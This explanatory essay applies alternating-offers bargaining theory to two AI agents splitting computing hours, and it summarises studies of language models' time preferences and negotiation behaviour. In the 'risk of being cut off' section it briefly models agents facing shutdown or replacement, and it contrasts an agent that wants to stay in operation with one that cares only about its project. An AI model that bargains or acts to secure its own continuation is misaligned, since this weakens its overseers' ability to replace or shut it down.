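Nash derived his solution from axioms, and Rubinstein derived his from a procedure. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects the two by comparing two versions of the alternating-offers game that differ in why the parties want to settle. In one, the parties discount later payoffs. In the other, they don't care about time, but each refusal brings some risk that the talks will end for reasons outside their control. As the discounting or the risk becomes very small, the outcome of each version approaches a Nash solution, but with a different disagreement point.

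The *breakdown risk*, p, is the chance that the talks end after a refusal. Each agent's gain is measured from what it gets if the talks break down. A responder that refuses keeps its prospective gain with probability 1 − p, so 1 − p acts as the discount factor. In equilibrium, the responder's gain is therefore 1 − p times what it would have gained as the proposer.

The product of the two agents' gains is the same whether A or B proposes, because each product contains one gain reduced by the factor 1 − p. Both proposals are efficient, so they lie on either side of the agreement with the highest product. As p shrinks toward zero, the two proposals converge on that agreement, which is Nash's solution.

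Suppose a breakdown would give A 30 hours and B none. With a 10% risk of breakdown after each refusal, A gets 66.8 hours if it proposes first and 63.2 if it responds first. With a 1% risk, the two figures are 65.2 and 64.8. As the risk approaches zero, both approach 65, the result of Nash's formula for fallbacks of 30 and 0.

If the pressure to settle comes from time, the agents reach the weighted Nash solution, with each agent's weight proportional to 1/r. With rates of 1% and 4%, A's weight is 0.8 and B's is 0.2. Relative patience therefore sets α, the bargaining-power number that Nash's axioms don't determine. If A and B are equally patient but A's payoff is the square root of its hours, the weighted product gives A 33 hours, the same as Nash's formula gave for a risk-averse A. Here A gets less because it is effectively less patient, since no risk is involved.

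The right disagreement point is what each agent would get if both refused every offer. If nothing can interrupt the talks, they would continue forever, and each agent would get only what it has while they last. In a wage dispute, for example, this would be what the firm and the workers each earn during a strike. If the talks can break down, they eventually would, and each agent would get its breakdown payoff.

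The choice of fallback can change the prediction a lot. Suppose A and B get no hours while they talk, and a breakdown would give A 30 hours and B none. If a breakdown is practically impossible and the agents are equally patient, the 30 hours are irrelevant and the split is 50 to 50. If the risk of a breakdown is the only reason to hurry, A gets 65 hours and B gets 35. Using the breakdown payoffs as the fallback in the first case would therefore overestimate A's share by 15 hours.

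Both pressures can operate together. Binmore and colleagues show that if breakdowns occur at rate λ and an agent's discount rate is r, its fallback is its breakdown payoff multiplied by λ/(λ + r), and its weight is proportional to 1/(λ + r). If λ and both discount rates are 1% per day, A's fallback is 15 hours and A gets 57.5 hours. A high breakdown rate makes differences in patience matter less, because it adds the same amount to both agents' discount rates.

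### Offers in whole units

Rubinstein's derivation assumes that a proposer can always ask for slightly more, which may not be possible if the hours come only in whole units. Suppose both discount factors are 0.995 and B expects 50 hours. Waiting one round would reduce the value of B's share by a quarter of an hour, so B would give up a tenth of an hour to avoid the delay, but not a whole hour. Since A can't ask for less than a whole extra hour, B would refuse any request for more, and the 50/50 split is stable. A split of 20 to 80 is stable for the same reason. Whenever both agents have a discount factor above 0.99, every division into whole hours is an equilibrium.

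van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, calculate how easily this happens with money. With interest of 10% a year, a smallest unit of one cent and rounds of one minute, every division of any sum up to about $52,600 is an equilibrium. With rounds of one day, the limit is only $36.50. Some equilibria also involve long delays. Both parties make hopeless demands until an agreed round, because whichever of them makes a reasonable offer too early moves the game to an equilibrium in which it gets nothing.

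Van Damme and colleagues conclude that Rubinstein's model is unbalanced, since it includes the tiny cost of a minute's delay but leaves out an equally tiny unit of money. Binmore and colleagues disagree. They think bargainers usually measure amounts more finely than they measure the cost of delay, in which case the unique prediction is still a good guide. How far the equilibria can differ depends on the size of the unit relative to the cost of a round. For equally patient parties with discount factor δ, van Damme and colleagues show that the gap between the first proposer's best and worst equilibrium is less than the unit divided by 1 − δ. With a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is ten hours if the unit is an hour, and ten minutes if it is a minute.

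The speed of software agents therefore both helps and hurts the theory's predictions. Suppose A and B divide the 100 hours in whole seconds and exchange one offer per second. At a rate of 4% per day, B loses less than a fifth of a second of computing time by waiting one second, even if it expects all 100 hours. A loses even less, so every split is an equilibrium, including 50 to 50 and 5 to 95. The agents could make finer offers by bargaining over lotteries. For example, A might ask for a 10% chance of one more second. If they can't use lotteries, the 80/20 prediction requires slower rounds or smaller units.

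### Discounting that changes over time

The standard model also assumes that each further round of delay reduces a payoff by the same fraction. But many studies have found that people often care a lot about whether something comes now or slightly later, and much less about the same delay later on. Economists call this *present bias*.

The prediction still holds when agents are present-biased. Kodritsch (2012), in *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, proves that there is still a unique equilibrium, with immediate agreement, if for both parties no later round of delay reduces a payoff's value by a larger proportion than the first. Of each party's discount factors, only the one for that first round affects the split. Suppose B loses 30% of a payoff's value if it comes one round from now, but only 1% more for each round after that. Against an A with a discount factor of 0.9, B gets 19 hours,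 the same as if it lost 30% in every round. Anyone who judged B's patience by its long-term plans would therefore greatly overestimate its share.

The opposite pattern can produce more than one equilibrium. In Kodritsch's example, Od and Eve divide a dollar, with Od proposing first. Od has a discount factor of 10/11. Eve values a payoff one round away at 99% of its immediate value, but treats anything two or more rounds away as worthless. The usual calculation gives Eve 90 cents, but in another equilibrium Od demands the whole dollar and Eve accepts.

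She accepts Od's demand because she can predict what she would do if she refused it. In the second round, she could get at most 9 cents immediately, since Od would accept no less than 91. If she demanded everything, Od would refuse and they would settle on 90 cents for her in the third round. With only one round to wait, those 90 cents would be worth 89 cents to her, so she would wait for them. But in the first round, they are two rounds away and worth nothing to her, so she gains nothing by refusing. She would like to commit to taking the 9 cents, but she knows that she would wait for the 90 when the second round came.

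*Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch 2018), a later paper by the same economist, finds that some departures from present bias also lead to delayed agreements, with offers that gradually increase. Kodritsch suggests that such preferences could arise when each generation bargains on behalf of a family or nation but cares less about its successors. An AI agent could have similar preferences if it runs for a fixed time and places little value on what happens after its replacement takes over.

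### What happens during the talks

In Rubinstein's model, the parties do nothing while they wait. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets them take actions in each round without an agreement, and these actions determine what both get in that round. If the parties are patient enough, the game can have many equilibria, including some in which agreement is delayed even though both are rational and fully informed. A and B would be in this position if each could slow down the other's current work while they argued over the cluster. Each could then respond to an unwelcome offer by changing how much it slowed the other's work in the next round, so their discount rates alone would no longer determine the split.

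Adding a third party can also remove the unique prediction. *Bargaining Games* describes an example by Shaked in which three players take turns to propose and all must agree. If their common discount factor is at least 0.5, every split of the pie is an equilibrium outcome. A player who asks for too much can expect one of the others to refuse, because whoever refuses then gets the whole pie. The formula for A and B therefore doesn't simply extend to a larger group of agents.

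### Agents that lose nothing by waiting

An AI agent may have no reason to prefer an early agreement. If only A is perfectly patient (δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ < 1), the formula gives A all 100 hours. If both agents are perfectly patient, the formula becomes 0/0. The two indifference conditions reduce to the same equation, x + y = 1, and every split satisfies it. Each agent can insist on its part of any given split forever, since delay doesn't make that part worth less to it.

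Even the exclusive right to make proposals doesn't help in this case. Osborne and Rubinstein show that any split can be an equilibrium, and so can permanent disagreement. In the disagreement equilibrium, the proposer demands everything and the responder always refuses. The proposer never makes a softer offer because both agents would treat it as a sign of weakness, and the proposer would end up conceding everything.

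The prediction changes abruptly when both discount rates reach zero. With divisible hours and regular turns, rates of 0.001% and 0.004% per day still give a split of 80 to 20, but rates of exactly zero allow any result. Two agents that are indifferent to delay need some other reason to settle, such as a deadline, a charge for each round or a risk that the talks will break down.

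## Where would an AI agent's patience come from?

How agents A and B divide their 100 hours of computing time depends on why each prefers to settle sooner. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) traces discounting in biology, economics and machine learning to three broad origins. An agent may be impatient by nature, it may risk never collecting a later reward, or it may measure the reward against a standard that changes over time, such as prices. AI agents can also face deadlines set by their tasks and charges for each round of talks.

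### Objectives that discount the future

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding successful actions. Designers usually apply a discount factor to a reward for each step before it arrives. Tannira and Bettencourt note that researchers mostly choose this factor for computational convenience. An agent that learned to discount this way could therefore be impatient for reasons unrelated to how much delay harms its principal.

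This kind of discounting also depends on the number of steps, not the number of seconds. Suppose a payoff loses 1% of its value to each agent with every step of delay, but A takes ten steps of reasoning per bargaining round and B takes one. The payoff then keeps only about 90% of its value to A each round, and A gets about 10 of the 100 hours even if it proposes first. Faster hardware wouldn't help A, because A would still take ten steps per round.

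If the surplus gains or loses value over time, both agents' discount rates shift by the same amount. With discount rates of 1% and 4% per day, A gets 80 hours. If computing gets cheaper and the hours lose 1% of their value each day, the rates become 2% and 5% and A gets 71. If the surplus instead grows by 0.5% per day, the rates fall to 0.5% and 3.5% and A gets 87.5. If it grew faster than 1% per day, A would rather postpone the deal.

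### A fixed cost for each round

Unlike discounting, a fixed loss per round doesn't depend on how much an agent expects to get. Rubinstein (1982) showed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* that, with such fixed losses, the side that loses less per round takes the whole surplus if it proposes first.

Suppose A loses the equivalent of 1 hour in each round without agreement, B loses the equivalent of 2, and neither discounts. If A expects x hours when it next proposes, B can offer it x − 1 now and keep 101 − x. One round earlier, A can offer B 2 hours less than that and keep x + 1. A's share therefore grows by an hour for every two rounds we work backwards. Since the talks have no last round, this continues until A gets all 100 hours.

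B accepts an offer of zero hours because refusing would leave it worse off. Its counter-offer would have to leave A 99 hours, so B would lose 2 hours by refusing and gain only 1. If B proposes first, it can keep 1 hour, because A would lose that much by going another round.

The size of the difference in fixed costs doesn't matter. If each round of delay took 1 hour from A and 1.01 hours from B, A would still get everything when proposing first. With discount rates of 1% for A and 1.01% for B, A would get 50.2 hours. Discounting limits how much A can demand because A loses more from delay when its share is larger. A fixed cost is the same whatever A's share, so it imposes no such limit.

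If the costs are equal, the game has many equilibria. Binmore and colleagues add that when the common cost is at most a third of the surplus, some of these equilibria involve delay, which can remain non-negligible even when the rounds are very short.

### Agents that pay by the token

Model providers usually charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent's bill for a round therefore depends on the model's price and the amount of text, not on how many hours the agent expects to win. This resembles Rubinstein's fixed cost, but the agents may also discount. If they do, and rounds are short, they settle on the split at which each would lose the same amount from one more round. If no such split exists, the agent that would lose less from another round takes nearly everything.

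The speed of the talks determines whether discounting or token charges matter more, because faster rounds reduce the loss from waiting but leave the charge per message unchanged. Suppose each hour is worth $10, so the surplus is worth $1,000. A discounts at 1% per day and pays 2 cents in tokens per round, while B discounts at 4% per day and pays 1 cent. If a round takes a day, the token charges hardly matter and A gets about 80 hours. If a round takes a minute, A gets about 51 hours. If a round takes a second, even B loses less than a twentieth of a cent per round through discounting, so B's 1-cent advantage in tokens outweighs A's lower discount rate and B gets almost the whole surplus.

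This prediction holds only if the surplus is finely divisible, since neither agent would give up a whole hour to save a cent or two. The agent must also care about the token bill. If its principal pays for the tokens and the agent's instructions don't mention them, the charge gives the agent no reason to hurry.

Rubinstein's model also doesn't let either side stop paying the costs of bargaining. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) studies a game in which each of two players privately decides, at the start of each round, whether to pay to stay in the talks. A randomly chosen player then proposes a split. If the other refuses, anyone who did not pay drops out, and a player left alone takes everything.

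When staying in uses few resources and both players are patient, each tries to outlast the other. Suppose the surplus is 100 hours, staying in takes 1 hour per round, and both discount factors are 0.99. In the symmetric equilibrium that Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch describe, each player spends that hour with a probability of 98%. The proposer demands all 100 hours, and a player that has spent the hour refuses. Each player's expected gain is worth only about 1 hour, so the contest wastes nearly the whole surplus.

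The waste disappears if each player can see whether the other has paid, so two firms might gain by letting their agents see each other's spending on the talks. The waste also nearly disappears if one player always holds out and the other always gives in, but then almost any efficient split is possible.

### The risk of being cut off

Talks may end early because an operator shuts an agent down or a session times out. Binmore and colleagues' model adds the rate of such events to each party's discount rate. If A and B discount at 1% and 4% per day, and there is also a 10% daily risk that the talks collapse and leave both with nothing, their effective rates are 11% and 14%. A's share of the 100 hours falls from 80 (4/5) to 56 (14/25).

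B gains 24 hours from this fragility. An impatient agent might therefore prefer to negotiate on an unreliable platform. In the model, the agents settle immediately, so B gets the better terms with almost no risk of a collapse.

A risk that affects only one agent can change the split much more. The result depends on what happens to the other agent afterwards.

| Event with a 10% daily risk | A's hours | B's hours |
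|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| The talks collapse and both get nothing | 56 | 44 |
| A successor with a different objective replaces A, and the talks continue | 27 | 73 |
| The operator shuts A down and B gets the whole cluster | 16 | 84 |

In the third row, only A's effective rate rises, from 1% to 11%, because A's objective gains nothing from hours that its successor wins, while B can continue the talks. In the fourth row, B also has a strong fallback. Even if B refuses every offer, its chance of getting the whole cluster is worth 71 hours to it, so the agents bargain over only the other 29.

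If the operator shuts A down but B can't use the cluster without A's agreement, the split is still 56 to 44, because the shutdown ends the talks for both. If a newer version replaces A but keeps its objective, the replacement doesn't set the objective back, and A still gets 80 hours. An agent that cares only about its project is therefore more patient under threat of replacement than one that also wants to stay in operation.

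### Deadlines and the last offer

If both agents know which round is the last, the one that makes the final offer has a large advantage. *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides (Osborne 2018), shows that with two rounds, the second proposer takes everything if delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal. If the second proposer has a discount factor of δ₂, the first proposer must offer it a share of δ₂ and can keep 1 − δ₂.

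In this example, A has a discount factor of 0.9, B has one of 0.7, and A proposes first. A gets 30 hours in a two-round game, where B makes the last offer, and 93 in a three-round game, where A does. Who makes the last offer matters less as the game gets longer. A gets 73 hours with ten rounds and 83 with eleven, compared with 80 with twenty and 81 with twenty-one. The last two figures are close to the result for open-ended talks.

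A deadline's effect depends on how much value the agents would lose by waiting until it arrives, so making offers faster doesn't weaken it in the same way, even though it allows more rounds. The table shows A's share when offers come very quickly and the discount rates are 1% and 4% per day.

| Time until the deadline | A's hours if A makes the last offer | A's hours if B makes the last offer |
|---|---|---|
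| 1 day | 99.5 | 2 |
| 30 days | 89 | 42 |
| 100 days | 82 | 73 |

Patience hardly matters with a day left, whether the agents can exchange ten offers or ten thousand. But a difference in speed could matter. If A needs one second to reply and B needs twenty, A may be able to time an offer so that B has time to accept it but not to counter. If neither agent can predict who will make the last offer, the deadline gives neither a clear advantage.

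A deadline may also apply to only one agent. Suppose B's project needs its hours within five days, while A's project can use them at any time. After the fifth day, B would have no reason to hold out for hours it couldn't use, so A could take all 100. If offers are rapid and they settle today, A gets about 98 hours.

### Do language models have time preferences?

*EconEvals* (2025) tried to measure language models' patience by asking 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. It repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

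The models' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers' reliability score, which is 1 if a single interest rate explains every choice, was at least 0.8 for all models but one. Giving the user one of 36 names had no significant effect on the six models they tested this way. But adding a name changes the prompt's wording very little, so this is a weak test of whether the preference is stable.

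If two agents really discounted the future at 3.8% and 11.4% per year, the standard formula would give the more patient one 75% of the surplus, provided they could divide it finely enough.

A different questionnaire produced very different discount rates. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used 27 standard questions from psychology to estimate a discount rate, k. A sum loses half its value when delayed by 1/k days. For people in the comparison group, k was 0.013, so a sum lost half its value after 77 days. For the language models, k was 0.0016 to 0.0025, so this took 400 to 625 days.

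By this measure the models were much more patient than people, yet even the lowest value implies that $100 now is worth the same as $158 in a year. The *EconEvals* rates imply $104 to $112. The two studies used different sums and mostly different models, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether either result measures a model's general patience.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then raised the later payment until a model changed its answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this gave a median k of 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire result. When they had it write out its reasoning first, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. On one question, it still chose $31 now over $620 in a week. On another, it switched when the later payment rose from $924 to $925, although the reasoning it gave for both answers favoured taking the money now.

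They also tested whether 30 models could account for a stated deadline. An investor could receive either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. If the investor's horizon is one to five years, only the first option pays in time. The best commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models, chose it 95% to 100% of the time. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose it only about half the time, and with a two-year horizon its answer always changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Weaker agents may therefore fail to account for even an explicit deadline.

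*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a similar inconsistency. An agent that discounts future payments should choose the later payment more often when the premium for waiting is higher and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models did not follow this pattern, including several designed to reason before answering.

Some answers may just imitate people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model explained how it chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller, earlier sums. It wrote that it had no sense of time or use for money, and that it had recognised a classic test and estimated where a typical person would switch. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, as Qwen3-4B's contradictory reasoning shows. But the models lost nothing by waiting in any of these tests, and in *EconEvals* they were choosing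 for someone else, so their answers may not predict what they would do when delay threatens their objective.

### Bargaining against a real clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested behaviour under actual time pressure. Two copies of the same model negotiated a job contract as a hiring manager and a candidate, with a limit of four, five or six minutes. Each message used as much time as it would take to speak at 150 words per minute. Some pairs saw only the total time at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds at each turn.

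With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, 4% of the pairs that knew only the total time reached a deal, compared with 32% of those that saw the remaining time. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, 98% to 100% reached a deal. The model could therefore negotiate an agreement, but it usually failed to act on the passing of time.

The countdown mainly made the agents more likely to accept offers. For a given deadline and payoff, the odds that an agent accepted an offer were six times higher with the countdown, while first offers were worth about the same. A repeated reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown, although it gave no information about the time left. Instructions to estimate the elapsed time raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2% to 36%, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's.

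An agent that ignores the passage of time acts as if it were more patient than its situation allows. In theory, this could win it a better deal from an opponent that gives in. The experiment used the same model on both sides, so it can't show whether this happens. Most pairs without a countdown reached no deal. The agents also had no clock, which a principal could easily provide.

Under these time limits, Qwen3-8B reached fewer deals when it used reasoning. Without reasoning, it reached deals in about 31% of negotiations, with or without a countdown. With reasoning switched on, it produced about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and ran out of time after a few turns. It then reached deals in 3% of negotiations with the countdown and in none without it.

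## When does the ability to walk away raise an agent's share?

An agent under time pressure may be able to refuse a poor deal if it can go elsewhere. In the running example, agent A can rent computing time from another provider, but only by giving up its claim on the 100 hours that it and agent B are dividing. In the alternating-offers game, such an outside option often makes no difference to A's share, even though one might expect any outside option to help A and a better one to help it more.

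### The outside option principle

Suppose A and B are equally patient and exchange offers quickly, so each expects 50 hours. After refusing any offer from B, A can leave and rent 30 hours elsewhere. A threatens to leave unless B gives it 65 hours. B can ignore the threat because, after refusing an offer, A would do better to make a counter-offer, which will get it about 50 hours, than to leave with 30.

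If the other provider has 60 hours, A would rather leave than accept 50, so B has to offer 60. B has no reason to offer more, since A can't get more than 60 by leaving or by continuing to bargain.

Under what economists call the *outside option principle*, an option raises its holder's share only if it is worth more than the holder would get by continuing to bargain. The holder then gets at least the option's value. For two parties with the same discount factor δ, Binmore and colleagues put the threshold at δ/(1 + δ) of the surplus, which is what the party responding to the first offer would get without the option. With δ = 0.9 and 100 hours to divide, the threshold is 47.4 hours. If A's option is worth 60 hours, A gets 60 when B proposes first and 64 when A does, because B would accept 36 hours now rather than wait a round for 40. As rounds get shorter, A's share as first proposer falls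 toward 60.

A common shortcut is to treat the option as A's disagreement point and split the difference. The table compares A's hours under the two rules.

| A's outside option | Outside option principle | Splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 95 |

The two rules differ because A can't use the rented hours while it is still bargaining. Hours that A receives during the talks make waiting easier, so each adds half an hour to its share. An option that A would never take doesn't make waiting easier. But once the option is worth more than 50 hours, each further hour adds a full hour to A's share. If a principal could secure 20 extra hours for A, A's share would rise by 10 hours if it received them during the talks, by nothing if they were added to an option worth 20 hours, and by 20 hours if they were added to an option worth 60.

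Splitting the difference is still correct if the only pressure to settle is a small risk that negotiations break down, and A would turn to the other provider if they did. So before predicting a split, we need to know whether A would leave by choice or only because negotiations broke down.

### Options for the weaker side

An outside option is more likely to raise an agent's share if the agent would get little without it. With discount rates of 1% per day for A and 4% for B, A gets 80 hours and B gets 20. An option worth 30 hours doesn't help A, which already gets more than that. If B has the option, A has to offer 30 hours, so B recovers 10 of the hours it had lost through impatience.

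The effect is even clearer when each round of delay takes a fixed number of hours from each agent, because a modest alternative then protects an agent from getting nothing. Suppose each round takes 1 hour from A and 2 from B, and A proposes first. B gets nothing if it has no alternative. If B can leave for an option worth 10 hours, A's best choice is to offer it 10. B can't do better by refusing and making a counter-offer. It would have to leave A 89 hours, since A could wait another round and get 90, less the 1 hour lost to waiting. B would keep 11 hours but lose 2 to the delay, which leaves 9, less than the 10 it could get by leaving.

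An option is worth what remains after subtracting everything the agent gives up to take it. Suppose the other provider offers A 60 hours, but moving A's data there takes the equivalent of 15. The option is then worth only 45, and in an evenly matched bargain A gets 50, the same as if it had no option. If both agents have options that beat what they would get by bargaining, they don't reach a deal.

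### Who can leave, and when

So far, A could leave only after refusing an offer, which always gave B a last chance to keep A in the talks. Binmore and colleagues think this captures traditional face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with Avner Shaked's model of "high tech" markets, where traders make binding deals quickly by telephone. In that model, a party can also leave after the *other* side refuses its offer, so it can present any offer as final.

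Shaked found several equilibria in this version, and the other side believes the threat to leave in only some of them. Suppose again that offers are rapid and A's option is worth 60 hours. In one equilibrium, A demands all 100 hours and leaves if B refuses, so B accepts. B believes the threat because, if A stayed after a refusal, both agents would treat that as a sign of weakness, and A could then expect only about 60 hours, no more than it gets by leaving. In another equilibrium, B doubts the threat from the start and A gets about 60. Every split between these two is also possible. An option worth less than 50 hours still has no effect.

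Software agents bargain under rules that someone has written. Here, a rule that lets A close the session immediately after B refuses could gain A up to 40 hours.

Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested how timing affects human bargainers. In theory, the first proposer should get much more when proposers, not only responders, can leave after a refusal. A responder then can't threaten to delay the deal, because the proposer would leave instead. The results matched this prediction once Sloof allowed for a sizeable group of participants who disliked unequal splits.

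The principle also depends on the choice of model. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different bargaining game and reached very different conclusions about outside options, which Binmore and colleagues found worrying.

### Imposing a settlement

Some alternatives to agreement let a party try to take the surplus, as when a litigant goes to court or a state goes to war. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds this option to Rubinstein's game. A party that receives an offer can accept it, make a counter-offer or try to impose a settlement. If either party tries to impose one, the first party wins everything with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and each loses some utility in the attempt.

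A or B might impose a settlement by appealing to the cluster's operator, who would give all 100 hours to one of them. Suppose each agent loses the equivalent of 5 hours in an appeal. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 45 hours from an appeal, which is less than the 50 it gets by bargaining, so the right to appeal doesn't change the bargain. If A has a 75% chance of winning, A expects 70 hours from an appeal and B expects 20. Powell calls a party in A's position *dissatisfied* because it would prefer an imposed settlement to the ordinary bargain.

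At most one party can be dissatisfied, because the two values of an appeal add up to 90 hours and so can't both exceed shares that add up to 100. If B knows A's cost, it offers A 70 hours and keeps 30. Settling saves the two agents 10 hours of costs, and B gets all 10, because A's alternative only sets the minimum A will accept.

In Powell's model, however, each party knows only its own cost. Suppose B thinks A's cost could be anything from 0 to 20 hours, with every value equally likely. A accepts any offer of at least 75 hours minus its cost. A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves B less, and B does best by offering 67.5 hours. A refuses and appeals if its cost is below 7.5 hours, which has a 37.5% chance of being true.

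B's offer is in effect final, because A won't respond with a counter-offer. Suppose A would make one at several of its possible costs of appealing. B would never concede more than an appeal is worth to A at the lowest of those costs, so if A had that cost, it would do better to appeal immediately. The same argument then rules out a counter-offer at the next lowest cost, and so on.

The risk of an appeal depends on how far A's power exceeds what it would get by bargaining. With an even chance of winning, A never appeals. With a 55% chance, it appeals 25% of the time, and with a chance of 57.5% or more, 37.5% of the time. In Powell's model, war between states is least likely when the division they expect from fighting is close to the one they already have. Powell therefore disagrees with two schools in international relations, one holding that war is least likely between equally powerful states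 and the other that it is least likely when one side is much stronger.

### How people use their options

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle against splitting the difference, which they describe as a naive but frequent choice in economic models. In the cluster example, the two rules' predictions differ by 15 hours if A's option is worth 30 hours and by 20 hours if it is worth 60. In the experiment, the outside option principle performed well compared with splitting the difference.

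A later and broader experiment, however, largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied combinations of discount factors, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first. Bargainers often wasted part of the surplus. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between situations where the theory predicted larger differences, so the theory predicted the direction of an effect better than the exact split.

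Wages provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, cites work by Simon Jäger and colleagues, who found that sharp increases in unemployment benefits had little effect on wages. This fits the principle if few workers would choose unemployment over their job. If workers and employers split the difference instead, higher benefits would raise wages even for workers who would never quit.

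### Language models against a rigid opponent

An outside option can protect an agent only if the agent is willing to refuse a bad offer. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues compared agents trained by reinforcement learning, some simple fixed strategies and nine language-model variants. The agents negotiated over how to divide a set of items, and each agent had its own values for the items.

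Smithline and colleagues treated the choice of negotiator as a game. They had the agents play each other, estimated the average payoff for each pairing, and looked for equilibria, in which no user could gain by sending a different agent. An agent's *regret* is how much more its user could have gained by sending the best alternative. They also measured the total value the agents secured and whether either side would have preferred the other's items.

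OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o did best on total value and fairness combined and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Gradually adding strategic guidance to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes, so some of the poor results came from bad play rather than a weak bargaining position. o3-mini and GPT-4o are now well behind the best models, so this ranking may no longer hold.

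To test whether agents follow the outside option principle, an experimenter would need to vary one agent's option and keep everything else fixed, so comparing whole strategies isn't enough. If A's share stayed at 50 hours until its option passed 50 and then rose hour for hour with the option, the agents would be following the principle. If A's share instead rose by half an hour for every hour added to its option, they would be splitting the difference.

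### When the alternative is another negotiation

The rented hours had a fixed value. When an agent's alternative is to bargain with someone else, the value of that alternative depends on how the second negotiation would go, and economists call the outside option *endogenous*.

Suppose an agent is selling a block of computing time that it can't use itself. One buyer values the block at $100 and another at $60. If the first buyer were the only one, and the seller and buyer were equally patient, the price would be $50. With both buyers present, the price should be $60 under the outside option principle, since the seller could get up to that much from the second buyer. If the second buyer valued the block at only $30, the price would stay at $50.

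Binmore and colleagues report that the sale price depends on how the seller communicates with the buyers. If the seller announces a price that both buyers hear, and both can make counter-offers at the same time, the sale price is about $60. If the seller has to telephone one buyer at a time, and can switch to the other only when it is the seller's turn to make an offer, the sale price is about $50, the same as if there were only one buyer. The buyers never bid against each other, so the one on the phone need only match what the seller could get by continuing to bargain.

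Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who chooses one of two buyers to approach in each round. Either the seller or that buyer, chosen at random, then names a price. Very patient agents who ignore what happened in earlier rounds settle at $60 in this example. The seller almost always trades with the first buyer, but a tiny chance of selling to the second keeps the price up.

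If the agents can respond to past events, any price from $50 to $100 is possible. Low prices occur when the seller is expected to return to the same buyer after a failed round. Each buyer can then refuse without much fear of losing the block, so the two hardly compete. High prices occur when a refusal would send the seller to the other buyer for a long series of failed talks. The first buyer accepts a bad price to avoid this delay. The seller would go through with the delay because returning early would lead to a less profitable equilibrium.

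Abreu and Manea rule out these outcomes with two restrictions. Failed talks with a buyer must not make that buyer enormously more likely to trade, and the seller must not approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail. Under both restrictions, the price for very patient agents is again $60. The restrictions seem reasonable for many markets, but AI agents might not meet them, especially since an agent that remembers every past negotiation can base its behavior on any of them.

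The range of possible prices also narrows if chance decides which buyer the seller meets in each round. The price then can't fall below $55. With a second buyer who values the block at $30, random meetings make the price exactly $50, whereas a seller who chose whom to approach could still get anything from $50 to $100.

### Alternatives that depend on each other

In a larger market, each agent's alternative depends on the alternatives of the agents it might turn to. Talamàs warns that reasoning from these alternatives can become circular. For example, a graduate might demand a high wage from a Wall Street firm because other firms pay it, even though those firms pay it only because Wall Street does.

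In Talamàs's solution, every agent must be able to justify its payoff as the result of an ordinary Nash bargain with some partner, without citing its own outside option in that bargain. In one example, a chef and a maître d' can earn $100 together, a chef and a manager $80, a cook and a maître d' $60, and a cook and a manager $50. New people of every type keep arriving, so each can always find a partner of any type.

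Chefs and maîtres d' split their $100 evenly, because neither could do better elsewhere. A manager who wants to work with a chef has to match the chef's $50, which leaves the manager $30 of their joint $80. A cook who wants to work with a manager has to match the manager's $30, which leaves the cook $20 of their joint $50.

Changes pass down this chain but not up. If chefs and maîtres d' could earn $106 together, each would get $53. Managers' shares would fall to $27, and cooks' shares would rise to $23 because managers would accept less. But if a cook and a manager could earn $52 instead of $50, only the cook would gain. In a market of AI agents with this structure, a deal between two agents could therefore change the share of a third that deals with neither.

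The number of traders on each side of a market also affects each side's share. Binmore and colleagues describe a model by Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in which buyers and sellers meet at random, new traders replace those who leave, and every sale produces the same surplus. With three buyers for each seller, sellers get about three quarters of the surplus. If nobody replaces the traders who leave, the scarcer side gets almost all of it.

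### Three agents that must all agree

If a plan needs every agent's consent, no agent can turn to another partner. The split is still hard to predict, because any split is possible in Shaked's three-player game once the players are patient enough.

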